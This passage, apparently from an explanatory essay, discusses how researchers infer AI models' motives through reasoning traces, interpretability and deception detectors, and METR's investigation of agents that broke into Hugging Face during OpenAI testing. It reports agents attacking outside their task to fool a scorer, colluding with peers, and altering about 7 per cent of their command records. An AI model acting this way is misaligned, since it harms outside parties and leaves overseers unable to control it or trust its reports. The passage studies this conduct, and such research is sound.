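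Smith and colleagues think reasoning traces are sound evidence about current models but may not remain so. If a developer rewards a model for acceptable reasoning, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it acts. The trace would then be another statement the model was trained to make. Developers who want to keep learning from the reasoning therefore have a reason not to train on it, and OpenAI tries to avoid doing so.

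### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. The simplest method is to look at the probabilities it gives to different answers before the software picks one, as Shkolnikov did. Researchers can also look for patterns in its activations that appear when it treats a statement as false, then change those patterns to see whether its answers change. If such methods worked reliably, they could expose a model that behaved well only during tests, which observing its conduct in those tests could not do.

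Smith and colleagues point out that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they think researchers don't yet have enough of these. An apparent lie may be a learned reflex or part of a role in a story. It may also be sincere, because a prompt that seems to make a model lie can instead change what the model treats as true. If a detector doesn't flag such an example, researchers can't tell whether it failed or correctly found no deception.

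The program used with the brain scans to separate empathy from reciprocity had the same limit, since it could recognise a motive only after experimenters had created examples of it. Researchers can create examples more easily in language models, by training one to have a hidden goal. But Smith and colleagues expect that researchers will then have to ask again what the trained model believes and wants. A detector that recognises a crude, artificial goal may also miss one that developed another way.

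### How METR inferred a motive

In July 2026, AI agents hacked into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later tried to work out why, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

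Each agent's task was to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. Many agents had impossible tasks. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way, so they needed a way to fool it.

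Their belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up such a check. An observer who considered only what would actually have earned the agents a passing score would have misunderstood the attack. The agents' reasoning and messages showed what they expected, and the same kind of evidence would help explain Anthropic's refusal in February.

The agents had reasons besides their own scores. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that others could learn from the results. But recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told one of them that it had no score to lose. Such an agent may have given up almost nothing by helping, so its help is weak evidence that it put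 the group's success above its own.

A comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes the case of an agent that decided not to take part in the attack on Hugging Face after reasoning that the activity was malicious. A list of attackers would omit both this agent and one that never heard about the attack. The agent's reasoning distinguishes the two, although the published version of that reasoning is a paraphrase.

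METR's conclusion depends on records that the agents had tried to falsify, and about 7 per cent of them contained commands or results that an agent had altered. The alterations METR found were small tests, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, not human readers. METR found no sign that the agents were similarly interested in falsifying their reasoning, so the reasoning is better evidence than the record of commands. But METR can't rule out alterations it missed, and it had to leave much of the reading of these records to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

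The most direct test would have been to tell the same agents that nobody would check how they obtained the flags, and see whether they still attacked. METR could not do this because it had no access to the main model involved. It therefore inferred the motive from what the agents wrote and did, without a controlled comparison like the one Lynch and colleagues made.

### Models compared with people and firms

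Researchers with access to a model can test it in ways that nobody could test a person. Each woman in the Elaine experiments faced only one situation, but researchers can put the same model in several, starting from the same state each time, with no memory of the earlier ones unless they allow it. They can repeat this a hundred times, change one sentence, and look at the probabilities behind each answer. These tests can show which goal affects a particular model's conduct, as the labelling experiment did for Opus 4.8.

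What an observer learns about a model may apply only to that version, with those instructions and tools. A developer can change a model's conduct overnight with further training, and a customer can change it with a paragraph of instructions, whereas a person who takes a new job keeps her memories and habits. As with a company, the observer also has to ask whose goal she has found, since it may come from the developer, the customer or the model's training on other people's writing. She should find out who can change the goal before she relies on it.

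The sources of evidence about a model are also less independent than they look. A model's conduct in tests and its statements about its values come from the same training, and its developer may have shaped both to earn the same approval. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. Questioning many copies of a model doesn't help much, because they all share that training. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, which may be why they describe themselves so similarly.

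Finally, much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. They decide which tests to run and what outsiders may see, and they profit if customers trust the results. Two of the five researchers on the labelling experiment work for Anthropic, and its worst results were for Anthropic's own models. Because that finding goes against their employer's interest, it is more credible than a favourable one from the same source would have been.
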